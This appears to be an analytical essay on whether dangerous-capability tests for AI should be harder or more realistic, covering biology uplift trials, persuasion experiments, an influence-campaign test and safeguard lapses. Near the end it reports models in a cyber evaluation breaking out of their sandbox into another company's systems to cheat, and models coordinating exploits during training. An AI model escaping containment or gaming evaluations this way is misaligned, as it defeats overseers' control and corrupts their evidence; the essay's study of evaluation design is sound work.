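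Companies often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often rely on two premises. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in evaluations probably can't use it to cause harm. The second is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability appears. Once models pass the hardest test, the first premise no longer applies, because it is about models that fail. The second holds only if a harder test can detect abilities between the precursors models have already shown and the dangerous capability.

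### Righetti's forecast

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (August 2024), Luca Righetti criticized companies for making their tests only a little harder each time models pass the old ones. When a model fails a test, people are reassured, but when it passes, they argue about whether the test was realistic. The post appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a blog edited by Ajeya Cotra, who had also handled the grant for the FutureHouse laboratory test he discusses.

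Righetti thought that models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify locking down a model's weights or pausing development. He therefore wanted evaluators to agree first on a result that would clearly justify such costly measures, and then build a test that could produce it. His proposed trial would give each novice $50,000 and perhaps three months, and have them find their own protocol and equipment. He left open whether 5% of the novices succeeding would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

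His forecast about scores was roughly right, since models now outscore experts on most published biology tests. But companies have been more willing to act on weak evidence than he feared. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it treats its recent models as if they do. The trial that came closest to his proposal found no clear benefit from AI, so a company that had waited for its results would have had no reason to add safeguards in 2025.

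Companies have also taken bigger steps without a test result. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The company first wanted to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment standards. Still, six weeks is short, and a company can decide against a voluntary delay. Righetti's agreed test would matter most for a company or government that doesn't want to act.

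Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, similarly calls for agreement in advance. In 2023 his team learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. He advised against alerting the president immediately, because the team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

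For AI, Panjabi proposes triggers that are each paired with an action. One is evidence that someone without advanced training used a model to overcome laboratory problems that used to need expert judgement. None of his triggers requires a model to outperform experts, but they depend on someone noticing the event, and by then the model may have been available for months.

### Difficulty and realism

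An expert-level test can be too easy because it leaves out what makes the real work difficult. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Help with written plans does not reliably predict success in the lab, where the novice trial found no significant effect on finishing the whole sequence. Harder questions would not fix this, because they would test more obscure knowledge and still leave out the lab work.

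The alternative is to make the test more realistic, so that a model has to help the sort of person the threat model describes, under similar conditions. In the example, suppose 90% of dangerous models and 15% of the others would pass a realistic test. A pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 60%, and a fail would lower it to 3%. Both results are fairly informative because most models that are only good at quizzes would fail, whereas most dangerous models would also fail the harder test. It is uncertain whether any real test can do this, but the possibility is a good reason to try making tests more realistic before making them harder.

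A test can also look difficult because its grading is poor, in which case a low score isn't reassuring. Anthropic uses a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten targets, but Anthropic thinks the automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work, and it plans to drop the test.

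In early 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. Both high and low scores had to match real-world performance. The tasks also had to resist saturation, which it thought would probably mean challenging world-class experts for days or longer. It wanted difficult tasks because models were improving quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they had gone from under 2% at its release to 25%.

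Realistic tests saturate too, but evaluators lose less than when a quiz saturates. If beginners working with a model reliably finish a realistic version of the task, evaluators have learned most of what they wanted to know, and a harder version would add little information about that threat.

### When would a result change a decision?

A test is worth running for a decision only if at least one possible result would change that decision. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and that safeguards cost 10 units and prevent all of that harm. Safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. A company that puts that chance at 20% would add them. The harder test would move its estimate to either 83% or 13%, both above 10%, so the company would add safeguards either way and the test would not be worth running.

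Suppose that no safeguard would work, and the company can prevent the harm only by halting the project, at a cost of 50 units. Halting makes sense if the probability is above 50%. At 20%, the company carries on and expects 20 units of harm. With the harder test, it halts after a pass and carries on after a fail, which reduces the expected loss to 16.8 units, so the test is worth up to 3.2 units. Neither version of the expert-level test is worth anything for this decision, because even a pass before saturation raises the probability only to 44%. The realistic test would be worth 3 units, and the company would also learn from it when it could do without safeguards.

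Anthropic's practice fits the first case. It says in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. It went further on novel weapons, restricting access to Mythos 5.1's help with dual-use biology research (work that could serve good or harmful ends), as it had for Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. A harder test that put the model above CB-2 might have changed those restrictions little, but it could have led to other measures.

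*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an evaluation that misses a critical capability can lead to very risky decisions, while one that is too strict can needlessly restrict useful models. After needless restrictions, people may no longer trust the evaluation when a real risk appears. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger accepts some risk of needless restrictions and lost trust.

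Safeguards change which tests are most useful. Transformer quoted the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", meaning that companies could no longer argue that a model is safe by showing that it can't do dangerous things. They would then have to show that their countermeasures stop it from doing harm. Evaluators can test those countermeasures by having skilled people attack them, without knowing exactly how far the model exceeds an expert.

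### Decisions that still need a higher test

The argument that safeguards make harder tests unnecessary assumes the safeguards are working. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. How serious such a lapse is depends on how much the models could have helped those people, and a test on which models already score near the maximum is a poor guide to that.

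Companies also keep adjusting how strict their safeguards are. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests because they were stopping too much harmless work, though it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Looser filters let more requests through, and a dangerous request can do more harm when the model is more capable. A company that knows only that its model is "at least expert" has to guess how far to loosen its filters.

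Releasing a model's weights is an even harder decision, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take the release back. The developer therefore needs good evidence of what the model can do and what it adds to the tools people already have. A weaker model adds little if a more capable one is already free to download, but the two get the same score on a saturated test.

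A company that needs six months to prepare for its next threshold must forecast it at least that far ahead, and a forecast needs scores that are still rising. Even then, a forecast can miss a sudden jump. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, such a jump will come at some point in biology, and Anthropic's method may not catch it in advance. A harder test might not predict the jump either, but it could at least detect it when it happened.

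### Trials and expert judges

Uplift trials measure how much help a person gets, so their results don't depend on where experts score. But they need many participants when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in the novice laboratory trial. Trials with easier tasks can be smaller, but they measure something further from the threat. A full trial for novel weapons would require asking participants to make such a weapon.

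Red-teaming by experts is quicker and more flexible, since a specialist can follow up on a surprising answer. But the results get harder to interpret as models improve, because a leading specialist can recognise that an idea is new but may not be able to tell whether it would work. Transformer reported that several experts wanted the field to prepare for models that beat red-teaming exercises. Once models do, an evaluator who relies on these exercises would be in the same position as one with a saturated quiz, at a much higher cost.

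### Persuasion as an open-ended measure

Some measures have no ceiling at human level. Persuasion is the clearest example, because an evaluator can measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, whether the persuader is a human or an AI, and no expert has to write or mark an answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 6,923 people, most of whom chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, which were about British policy issues, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

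The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well against the AI. The AI still shifted people's opinions more than any human group did.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
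| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

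The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. So in this format the AI was about as good per word as the best humans. Evaluators who only asked experts to judge the quality of single messages might have missed most of the effect.

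But an open-ended measure can still be unrealistic. The participants were paid to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few strangers online would do. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was too small to detect, and so was the AI's effect on a new donation. For a threat model about lasting influence, the later numbers matter more.

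### The saturated influence-campaign test

Anthropic has two levels for harmful manipulation. To reach the second, Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing. Anthropic tests for this on simulated social media, where the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks and has to cope with obstacles such as account bans.

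In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was well short of being able to run such an operation alone. It had scored 23.5 out of 32 on one scenario and 26 on the other. By 1 September, a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safety training reduced had scored 29.5 and 28.5. Another six-point gain on the first scenario would exceed the maximum score.

Anthropic called the Tier 2 result inconclusive. The test seemed saturated, and the campaign's targets were copies of Claude playing users, so it was unclear whether real people would have come to trust the model or kept their new beliefs. More accounts or a longer campaign would make the test harder without answering that question. Anthropic says it is building a more realistic evaluation instead and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime.

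The persuasion experiments offer some of the missing evidence because they used real people and followed them for months. But they didn't involve false identities or relationships built over weeks, and a study that did would have to deceive its participants about politics.

Cyber security has open-ended measures that need no human targets. Help Net Security describes an Anthropic test with 1,829 published software flaws, of which Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. The test contains only known flaws, so a model can score at most about ten points above Mythos 5.2. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in live work on the Firefox browser. The number of new flaws a model finds has no fixed maximum, but it depends on how many are left and how much computing the search uses, so counts from different campaigns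 are only roughly comparable.

### What harder tests cost

Few people can write or grade a task at the limit of their field, and those people are also in demand for defensive work and red-teaming. If nobody knows the answer and no measurement can check it, a test that every model fails may contain a mistake.

The tasks may also be hazardous. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. CSIS cites a timeline that says models in training had coordinated exploits through shared infrastructure weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. A task that no expert can complete may look much like an impossible one to a model, so evaluators who set one need stronger containment than they would for an ordinary exam. In biology,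 a correct answer to a sufficiently realistic test of novel weapon design would itself be hazardous, because it would be a design for such a weapon.
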